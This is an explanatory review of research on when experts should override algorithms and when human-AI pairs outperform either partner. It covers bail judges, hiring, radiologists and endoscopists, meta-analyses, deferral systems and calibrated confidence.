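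The comparison depends on the two judges having similar caseloads. It also tests the algorithm only on the additional detentions, because the 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm decided every case, researchers have to assume how people whom even lenient judges detain would have behaved, or at least limit how badly they might have behaved if released. The recorded misconduct also has to be what judges are trying to prevent. A judge may predict a defendant's risk correctly and still release him because he has small children.

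Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that letting their algorithm decide instead of judges could cut the jail population by 42 percent with no change in crime. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that a key problem was judges responding to noise as if it were signal.

These results don't show what a judge adds once she has seen the score.

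### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who did have the score. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system rated each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and, separately, for the risk of a new arrest. About 16 percent of defendants received a 6 for new arrest, which led to a recommendation to detain. The recommendation for everyone else was release, often with regular check-ins.

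Judges could override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing (counting those who couldn't pay bail as detained) and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention, more than half of the people who stayed in jail were people it had recommended releasing.

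A judge might override because she wants to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers do, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate)

Here *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are rearrested. If a judge releases 85 percent of defendants, the benchmark is the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. A positive Δ*M* means her choice of whom to release led to more misconduct than following the algorithm's ranking would have.

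The benchmark group includes people whom some judges jailed, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate its misconduct rate. The court rotated judges through shifts, which made assignment close to random among defendants who came in at the same time. For each cutoff on the risk score, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate for defendants below the cutoff against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, where every outcome would be known. At the lower scores at least one judge usually released everyone, so the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data. Without this step, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on how many of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved.

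With it, an estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates, which amounts to about 300 additional offences a year. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 42 to 97 percent. The interval for the 90 percent figure starts at about 78 percent. According to its abstract, the version in the Review of Economic Studies has the same 90–10 split between judges.

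The averages show how an override can be worse than chance. Among defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent misbehaved, but an estimated 14.7 percent of all defendants would have misbehaved if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83 percent, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the people they jailed would have misbehaved. This rough calculation suggests that the judges as a group jailed people who were safer than those they released. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants but raised the number who misbehaved from about 13 to about 15 per 100 people arrested.

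The judges might have been pursuing a goal that the measure leaves out. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The result hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted each offence by its cost to society: 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Results were also similar when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing than arrests do. Within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges still did worse. The city's algorithm was only a points table, and 95 percent of judges did worse than a machine-learning model built from the same inputs.

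### What the better judges did differently

To see what set the successful judges apart, Angelova and colleagues classed each of the 62 judges as low-skill if the data gave at least a 90 percent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group can therefore include judges who probably do somewhat worse than the algorithm. Even so, its misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

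High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, sex, race, party and having been a prosecutor didn't predict which judges were high-skill. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill.

High-skill and low-skill judges also used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues showed this by modelling each group's decisions, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The two models performed almost identically, and a little worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. In lens model terms, the high-skill judges had enough knowledge outside the model to outweigh their inconsistency, whereas the low-skill judges would have done better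 to apply their usual rule every time.

Judges got the additional information mostly from a written report, because they generally made up their minds before the hearing. The hearing took place by video, usually lasted under five minutes and rarely included a question from the judge. The report listed details that the score did not use, such as the defendant's address, a full description of the charges and any warning from the officer who had prepared it. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact helped much in predicting risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

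Low-skill judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. The additional detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, low-skill judges gave more weight to race, and high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

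The high-skill judges' success is harder to interpret because of how they used those facts. They set money bail less often and ordered drug and alcohol conditions or supervision more often. Treatment and supervision may prevent misconduct, so part of the judges' advantage could come from reducing defendants' risk rather than predicting it. Reducing risk would still be a good reason to have a judge, but it is a different skill from spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

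### What an override costs the judge

A judge's reasons for overriding may have little to do with prediction. Albright models a bail judge in Kentucky as weighing the criticism she can expect from each choice. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge counts each detention as 1 unit of harm to her reputation and misconduct after a lenient decision as 5. The expected harm is then 0.5 from money bail and 5 × *p* from leniency, where *p* is the probability of misconduct, so she sets money bail whenever *p* is above 10 percent. If a recommendation from the legislature lets her share the blame, so that misconduct does only 2.5 units of harm, her threshold doubles to 20 percent, even though her estimate of the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

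The 2011 law allowed a test of this account. Judges could already see the risk categories, so if recommendations matter only for the information they carry, the new one should have had no effect. Instead, decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

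The law also required judges to consider the categories, which some may have been ignoring, so the score could have caused part of the rise. Albright's estimate for marginal cases already allows for this. She also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for people charged with a misdemeanor who had a score of zero. Any judge could tell that these people were low risk without an algorithm.

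Fear of blame can also discourage a judge from being more lenient than the algorithm recommends. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. One of the critics' objections was that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, treat a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have an incentive to follow. Under such pressure, an expert may follow advice that she has good reason to think is wrong.

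Elections provide some evidence of this pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little throughout. Albright suggests that fear of blame could also explain why the mid-Atlantic judges became harsher after an unrelated violent crime. If so, some of the detentions that look like poor prediction in that study are self-protection.

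The same recommendation can have unequal effects because judges don't all respond to it equally. In a 2024 draft of her paper, Albright reports that the Kentucky recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received lenient bail at similar rates. If every judge had followed the recommendation, differences in risk scores would have left Black defendants 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

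Most of the racial difference in response to the law came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have her own response, the racial difference shrank by about three quarters. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 finding that attributes more of the gap to judges treating the same rating differently by race, reading "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. That is compatible with Albright's figures, but going by them, it probably explains the smaller part of the gap. The 2025 version of her paper leaves out the racial analysis, so these numbers deserve more caution than her main result.

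### Hiring managers, doctors and radiologists

Evidence from hiring points the same way as the bail results. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Managers who more often chose lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones hired workers who left sooner. Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so the researchers compared managers who faced similar applicants. They found that frequent overriding went with worse hires, though some individual overrides may have been good decisions.

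The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Jason Abaluck and others on guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines. But Angelova and colleagues also cite a finding by Amy Finkelstein and others that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less than other people do. Doctors may know something the guidelines omit, though they could also be overconfident.

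Radiologists have useful knowledge that an algorithm lacks, but they may not use its predictions well. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), professional radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average. In the bail study, by contrast, extra information seems to have made most judges' decisions worse.

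Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to two errors by radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Suppose a radiologist thinks pneumonia is as likely as not before she reads an X-ray. Her reading favours pneumonia by 3 to 1, and so does the AI's. If the two readings were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. But both come from the same image. If the AI has only detected the shadow she already noticed, its agreement adds no information and the probability should stay at 75 percent.

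Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, a coauthor, and the physician Eric Topol later argued for clearly separating human and AI roles. That would eliminate most overrides without assuming the algorithm is better on every case, since radiologists would decide some cases without seeing its answer. This separation works only if someone can sort the cases correctly beforehand.

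### Whether to forbid overrides

If most overrides do harm, an agency might forbid them. The mid-Atlantic figures suggest that a ban would have led to more accurate decisions than letting every judge override. But those figures are evidence for the algorithm's ranking of defendants, not for the cutoff its designers set between release and detention, because the study held each judge's release rate fixed.

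The cutoff for recommending release mattered a great deal in Kentucky. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent after the law. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. A ban on overrides would have replaced the judges' view of how many people to release with the legislature's. An agency that wants only the better predictions could let judges choose how many people to release and use the algorithm to choose which ones.

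Banning overrides would also lose what the high-skill judges add. Letting only those judges override would avoid that loss, but they are hard to identify. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases in less than three and a half years and released about 500 defendants. With a misconduct rate near 16 percent, the standard error of that judge's measured rate is about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the high-skill group's 1.5-point advantage. Distinguishing that advantage from luck with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 2,800 cases, or more than 15 years at the same pace.

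A judge's track record still partly predicts her later performance. A judge who did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. This may be enough to decide who needs training, but it is hardly enough to decide who may override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that high-skill judges use, and giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who misbehaved. That feedback would not show judges which defendants they had detained by mistake.

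The argument for a ban on overrides is weaker where a decision has aims that the algorithm doesn't score. Bail is unusual in having one legal aim that researchers can measure. At sentencing, a judge may also consider how much a person deserves punishment. A judge who gives a short sentence to a young offender with a high risk score may fully accept the prediction but think him less to blame. University admissions also have several legitimate aims. In these cases, more reoffending or lower grades after an override would be a drawback, but wouldn't show that the override was a mistake.

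Conditions can also change, or the algorithm can break down. The mid-Atlantic results come from a period when officials had recently updated the tool and it was working as intended. The city stopped using it in early 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews. At a child-abuse hotline, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that call workers were more likely to override risk scores that the system had calculated incorrectly. The workers were catching failures of the system itself, which are rarer and more consequential than ordinary disagreements about a case. A study of average overrides made while the system is working provides little evidence of how valuable it is to catch such failures.

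An agency could try to keep this protection, while allowing for broken-leg cases, by requiring a reason for each override, but the requirement has to be demanding to have much effect. In Kentucky, a judge could meet it by saying "flight risk" to an officer on the phone. The mid-Atlantic city had stricter rules for the officers who prepared its reports. They could recommend an override only in specified situations and with a supervisor's approval, and they did so in about 8 percent of cases. Nearly all of those recommendations were to detain, the decision in which a mistake would be least likely to be discovered.

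## When an expert and an algorithm together beat either alone

A doctor who makes poor use of an AI's advice may still do better with it than without it. Suppose she gets 70 percent of cases right alone, the AI gets 80 percent right, and she gets 75 percent right with its advice. Her 5-point gain is augmentation, which means that a person does better with an algorithm than alone. Synergy, which many papers call "complementarity", means that the two together do better than either alone. To achieve it, this pair would have to get more than 80 percent of cases right.

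Which standard matters depends on whether the algorithm could decide by itself. If a judge has to make the decision, augmentation is a good enough reason to provide a score, because the alternative is a judge without one. But if a hospital could let an AI read scans without a doctor, involving a doctor who lowers accuracy from 80 to 75 percent needs some other justification.

### What the experiments found

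Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

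On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, so the experiments found augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI did better than about 74 percent of people without one. But the experiments did not find synergy on average, because the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever partner was better alone (95 percent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39 below).

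The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks, with an AI of equal accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
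| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and her coauthors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. Knowing this would have helped the participants a lot in the hotel task. If their mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right about 88 percent of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27), but the participants apparently couldn't tell which one was right.

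Part of the reversal follows from the definitions, though. When the person is the stronger partner, synergy and augmentation both mean beating the person. When the AI is stronger, synergy means beating the AI, yet a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Someone who starts from her own weaker answer and moves only part of the way towards the AI's will do better than she would alone, but worse than the AI.

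The type of task also mattered. Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, had an average loss of 0.27. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, had an average gain of 0.19. That gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Researchers had paid much more attention to explanations of the AI's answers and displays of its confidence, but these made no significant difference.

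Most of those experiments used AI that classifies or predicts. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026. The two sets of studies barely overlap, but the pattern is the same. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53, but scored 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

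The estimate of 0.35 rests on much less evidence than the estimate of 0.53, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone. Researchers who take that measurement may study different tasks or stronger systems than researchers who don't. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. The estimate for augmentation may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished.

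In the update, people gained more from an AI that outperformed them, mainly in decision tasks. On creation tasks, people and AI performed about equally when each worked alone. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Explanations were also associated with more augmentation, unlike in the 2024 review. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these findings as exploratory, because they ran many comparisons without correcting for their number and because features of experiments often occur together. For example, an experiment that divides the work may also have more skilled participants or a more suitable task.

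AI agents did nearly all of the update. OpenAI models screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records, assessed the 2,403 papers that passed and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in almost 10 percent of the 420. The human authors also checked 30 papers per stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The review accepts only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review takes time, it has little evidence on the newest models.

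### Eight patterns of right and wrong

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) breaks each case into three answers: the person's answer before seeing any advice, the AI's answer, and the final decision. This shows how a pair gains or loses accuracy, which an average can't. Each answer is right or wrong, so there are eight possible "reliance patterns", each written as a three-digit code in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept her answer.

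The paper applies this to seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made their final decision. The counts below are for radiologists who classified knee lesions on MRI scans and endoscopists who diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Everyone was wrong throughout | 82 | 1,126 |
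| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The doctor wrongly kept her own answer | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The doctor rightly took the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The doctor wrongly took the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | The doctor rightly kept her own answer | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Everyone was right throughout | 947 | 6,464 |

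The condition for synergy follows from adding up the patterns. Write *p*₁₀₁ for the share of cases with pattern 101, and so on. The final decision is right in the patterns that end in 1, and the AI is right in those with 1 in the middle. Subtracting one total from the other cancels *p*₀₁₁ and *p*₁₁₁. Doing the same with the patterns that begin with 1, where the doctor's first answer is right, cancels *p*₁₀₁ and *p*₁₁₁:

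Final accuracy − AI accuracy = (*p*₁₀₁ − *p*₀₁₀) − (*p*₁₁₀ − *p*₀₀₁)

Final accuracy − human accuracy = (*p*₀₁₁ − *p*₁₀₀) − (*p*₁₁₀ − *p*₀₀₁)

There is synergy exactly when both lines are positive (Theorem 4 in the paper). The first bracket in each line compares good and bad ways of settling disagreements. The last bracket is the loss from abandoning shared answers that were right, minus the gain from abandoning shared answers that were wrong. If the doctor never abandons a shared answer, the last bracket is zero, and she beats the AI only if she is right more often than wrong when they disagree and she keeps her own answer.

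The radiologists in the MRI study did slightly better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself. The table contains 1,548 decisions, although the study's 12 radiologists and 120 lesions would give 1,440. The radiologists' first answers were right 76 percent of the time, the AI's answers 80 percent and the final decisions 77 percent. The radiologists rightly overrode the AI 202 times but wrongly kept their own answer 238 times. Including the few cases in which they changed an answer they shared with the AI, they made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI and 15 more than they had alone.

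The possible gain was large. Either the radiologist or the AI was initially right in all but 83 of the 1,548 cases, so someone who chose the correct answer whenever they disagreed, and kept their answer whenever they agreed, would have been right about 95 percent of the time. To beat the AI, the radiologists would have needed to accept its correct answer in only 47 more of the 238 cases, without accepting any more of its mistakes.

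Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which an AI that is much better than its users keeps them from making corrections they could have made. The MRI counts don't fit that description well. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, including 91 percent of those in which they were right, so they made most of the corrections available to them. Their problem was that they also kept it in 84 percent of the disagreements in which they were wrong.

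The endoscopists were much better at telling whether they or the AI was right. They took the AI's answer in 77 percent of the disagreements in which it was right and in 36 percent of those in which they were right. Alone, the endoscopists were 77 percent accurate and the AI was 73 percent accurate. Together they reached 80 percent. The endoscopists also changed answers they had shared with the AI more often than the radiologists did. This helped slightly, correcting 245 mistakes but losing 173 correct answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that discussing or averaging two answers can lead to a third.

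Three of the seven studies found synergy. Doctors alone were more accurate than the AI in those three and less accurate in the other four, which matches the reversal in the 2024 review. However, researchers simulated the AI in five of the studies, including the MRI one. Simulated mistakes may not fall on the cases that are hard for a real system, so those five studies are weak evidence about how often doctors and a real AI go wrong on the same patient. The two studies with a real AI, on colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, both found synergy, but the X-ray study had only 288 decisions.

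Theorem 4 is useful for finding where a pair loses accuracy. A hospital that learned its radiologists were producing pattern 010 would know that teaching them to be more sceptical of the AI would make things worse. But the theorem holds for any set of right and wrong answers, so a designer can't use it to work out how to turn 010s into 011s without also turning 101s into 100s. A doctor who disagrees with the AI can't tell which pattern she is in, because that depends on the correct diagnosis, which she is still trying to find. The theorem also counts every mistake equally, whether it is a missed tumour or an unnecessary follow-up test.

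### Why two good predictors are not enough

Having both partners state how sure they are and then combining the two numbers solves the doctor's problem less well than it seems, even if both are honest and accurate about their uncertainty. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that 70 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 70 percent chance of illness are ill. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for turning the partners' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that a rule can meet even the low standard of doing at least as well as the *less* accurate partner in every possible situation only if it always follows the same partner, with one exception.

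A small example, built with the method in their proof, shows what goes wrong. A doctor and an AI each estimate the probability of illness for 24 patients, and the rule is to diagnose illness if the average of the two estimates is above 50 percent.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
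| 7 | Ill | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | Healthy | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 7 | Ill | 70% | 100% | 85% |

The doctor and the algorithm are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the doctor gives five patients a 40 percent chance of illness, and two of them are ill. If each partner diagnoses illness above 50 percent, each is right about 19 patients. The average of their estimates is above 50 percent for every patient, so a diagnosis based on the average is right about only 18. Following whichever partner is more confident gives the same 18.

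The rule fails on the six healthy patients. Of all the patients who receive a 70 percent estimate, 70 percent are ill, but none of those to whom the other partner gives 40 percent are. Calibration describes each partner's estimates separately, so it doesn't show how their errors are related. Anyone with records of both estimates and the outcomes would notice that 40 and 70 together mean a healthy patient, and could then diagnose all 24 patients correctly. But they couldn't rely on this pattern at another clinic, where the same pair of estimates might always mean illness.

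The exception is when a calibrated partner gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent. Nothing the other partner knows can change that, so following the certain partner is always safe. An estimate of 95 percent isn't enough. This allows a modest form of collaboration in which one partner makes all the decisions and the other only corrects obvious mistakes, as with Meehl's broken leg. But people who feel certain are often wrong, so the exception is narrower in practice.

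The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by how many are correct. When the partners report probabilities scored by squared error, averaging never does worse than the worse partner. Peng and colleagues identify two things that make combination work in other settings. One is independence, as when jurors reach their verdicts separately and the majority is more reliable than any one of them. The other is learning from past cases how the partners' answers relate to each other and to the truth.

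When the two partners have independent information, the gain can be large. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a very rare disease. Suppose 1 in 100 patients has it, and treatment makes sense only above a 50 percent chance. The doctor and the AI each find signs that are 20 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. Either set of signs alone raises the chance to about 17 percent, so neither partner would treat anyone. If the signs are independent, together they raise it to about 80 percent, so an AI that is useless by itself could be very valuable to this doctor. But if both have found the same sign, the chance stays at about 17 percent.

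An AI's value as an assistant depends on how much it adds to what the doctor already knows, minus what she loses by using it badly, so its accuracy is a poor measure of that value.

### Dividing the work in advance

The simplest way to avoid bad decisions about whom to trust is to divide the task beforehand, with the expert doing some parts and the algorithm doing the rest, so that there are no disagreements to settle. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review tried this. Their average synergy was 0.22, but with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, it could easily be zero or negative. The 2026 update found that dividing the work was associated with more synergy, though this doesn't prove that the division caused it.

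Vaccaro and colleagues think dividing the work may also explain why creation tasks did better. When making a picture, a person can supply the idea while the AI does the routine work of filling it in. In the decision tasks, both partners usually produced a complete answer and the person had to choose. A diagnosis can be divided too. A doctor could examine the patient and record the findings, and a formula could combine them with the test results. The research on clinical prediction supports this division.

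A fixed division of work between people and AI requires knowing which is better at each part, and that can change. An organisation that assigned routine drafting to AI and checking to people a few years ago may find that AI is now better at some of the checking.

### Systems trained to pass cases to a person

Instead of dividing each task, a system can divide the cases. Social media companies do this with content moderation, where software removes posts that clearly break the rules and passes ambiguous ones to people. In "learning to defer", developers train the system to make that choice. For each case, it compares two probabilities and passes the case on if

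Pr(person is right, given what the system sees) > Pr(AI's best answer is right, given what the system sees).

Developers therefore need information about the person's strengths as well as the AI's, which is the joint information missing from the setting of the no-free-lunch theorem. To get it, they need past cases with both the person's answer and the correct one. Bail records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

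Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that this method can fail to use the experts who could help most, those who know things the system doesn't. Suppose the AI is right about 80 percent of a group of scans that look alike to the system. The doctor knows the medical history of half the patients. She is right about 95 percent of those and 55 percent of the others, or 75 percent overall. The system can't see which patients she knows, so it compares her 75 percent with the AI's 80 percent and gives her none of the scans. Accuracy stays at 80 percent, but it would be 87.5 percent if she took the patients she knows and left the rest to the AI.

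More training data wouldn't fix this, because the system still wouldn't have the information that separates the two groups. Letting the doctor choose which cases to take might help, provided she recognises the ones where her knowledge is useful. When she has no private information, a system that gets better at predicting when she will be right also contains more of her knowledge, and eventually it may do as well without her.

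Tests of these systems often use artificial experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sorted people's labels for a set of small images into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each expert was reliable on only four of the ten categories. The system learned to send images to more suitable experts. The limits of real specialists' knowledge are probably less clear, so the system may not work as well in a hospital.

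### Second readers

In double reading, two readers examine the same case separately and a rule combines their answers. The second reader can be an AI. Suppose each reader detects 80 percent of diseased patients and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The hospital can act if either reader raises an alarm, or only if both do. These are the expected numbers of mistakes per 1,000 patients:

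| Rule | 10 of 1,000 are ill | 500 of 1,000 are ill |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 2 missed, 99 false alarms | 100 missed, 50 false alarms |
| Act if either raises an alarm | 0.4 missed, 188 false alarms | 20 missed, 95 false alarms |
| Act only if both do | 3.6 missed, 10 false alarms | 180 missed, 5 false alarms |

Requiring both alarms makes the fewest mistakes when the disease is rare, and acting on either makes the fewest when it is common. Campagner and colleagues make the same general point. But a screening programme could reasonably prefer more false alarms to more missed patients, and when 10 in 1,000 are ill, requiring both alarms nearly doubles the number missed. A third option is to send only the disagreements to another reader. According to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), synergy among several people and AI systems depends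 on who takes part, in what order they work and how their answers are combined, so a result for one arrangement may not hold for another.

A formula can also combine the person's answer with the AI's. A method by Gavin Kerrigan and colleagues, which Nalisnick's team examines, uses the AI's probability and past records of how often the person makes each kind of mistake. If the AI gives a skin lesion a 60 percent chance of being malignant, the odds are 1.5 to 1. The doctor then calls the lesion malignant. If she does that for 80 percent of malignant lesions and 20 percent of benign ones, the formula multiplies the odds by 4. The odds become 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86 percent.

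This again assumes that her mistakes and the AI's are independent once the truth is fixed. Nalisnick and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't, using 28,997 human classifications of photographs. The people and the AI saw the same images, and the best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined predictions, because the formula counted shared evidence twice. In a second test, on skin lesions, they simulated the human partner. Calibrating the AI better did improve the combined predictions when this partner had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the AI had only the image. A hospital choosing a second reader should therefore look for one with different information, even if that reader is less accurate.

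### Confidence that tracks correctness

Most AI systems in use show a person an answer, often with a confidence score. For the score to help her decide when to accept the answer, it must be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong, a property psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. An AI that is right 66 percent of the time and always reports 66 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help her find the mistakes. One measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50 percent the score is uninformative, and at 100 percent it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

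Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people, each assigned to one of five AI assistants. Each person watched a three-second animation of coloured dots, picked the most common of four colours, and then saw the assistant's answer and confidence before making a final choice.

| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
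| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People with the least accurate AI did as well as any other group, and significantly better than people whose AI was more accurate but whose confidence was less informative. They also came close to the highest accuracy they could have achieved, which is about 81 percent if a person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Someone who knew exactly when this AI was right would reach that figure by following it on the 55 percent of trials it got right and deciding the rest herself, with 57 percent accuracy.

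The experiment's design favoured the idea, because participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials and could learn what the AI's scores meant. Judges and radiologists rarely get that feedback. This may be one reason the 2024 review found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. Another may be that scores in ordinary systems are less sensitive than those Li and Steyvers designed.

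A person's private knowledge also affects how she should read the score. An AI's 80 percent confidence can be accurate across all cases but far too high for those where an experienced doctor confidently disagrees. Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, whose work inspired Nalisnick's team, argue that the AI's confidence should be accurate at each level of the person's confidence. Developers must therefore collect the doctor's judgements along with the outcomes, as they would for a system that passes cases to her.

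### When the algorithm gets better

Improving an algorithm does not necessarily improve how well an expert and the algorithm perform together. In a user study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that Nalisnick's team cites, improving the AI lowered the performance of people working with it. Amin and colleagues show how this can happen, using a mathematical model of a person who treats the AI's advice as independent of what she already knows. Researchers have found that radiologists also make this error.

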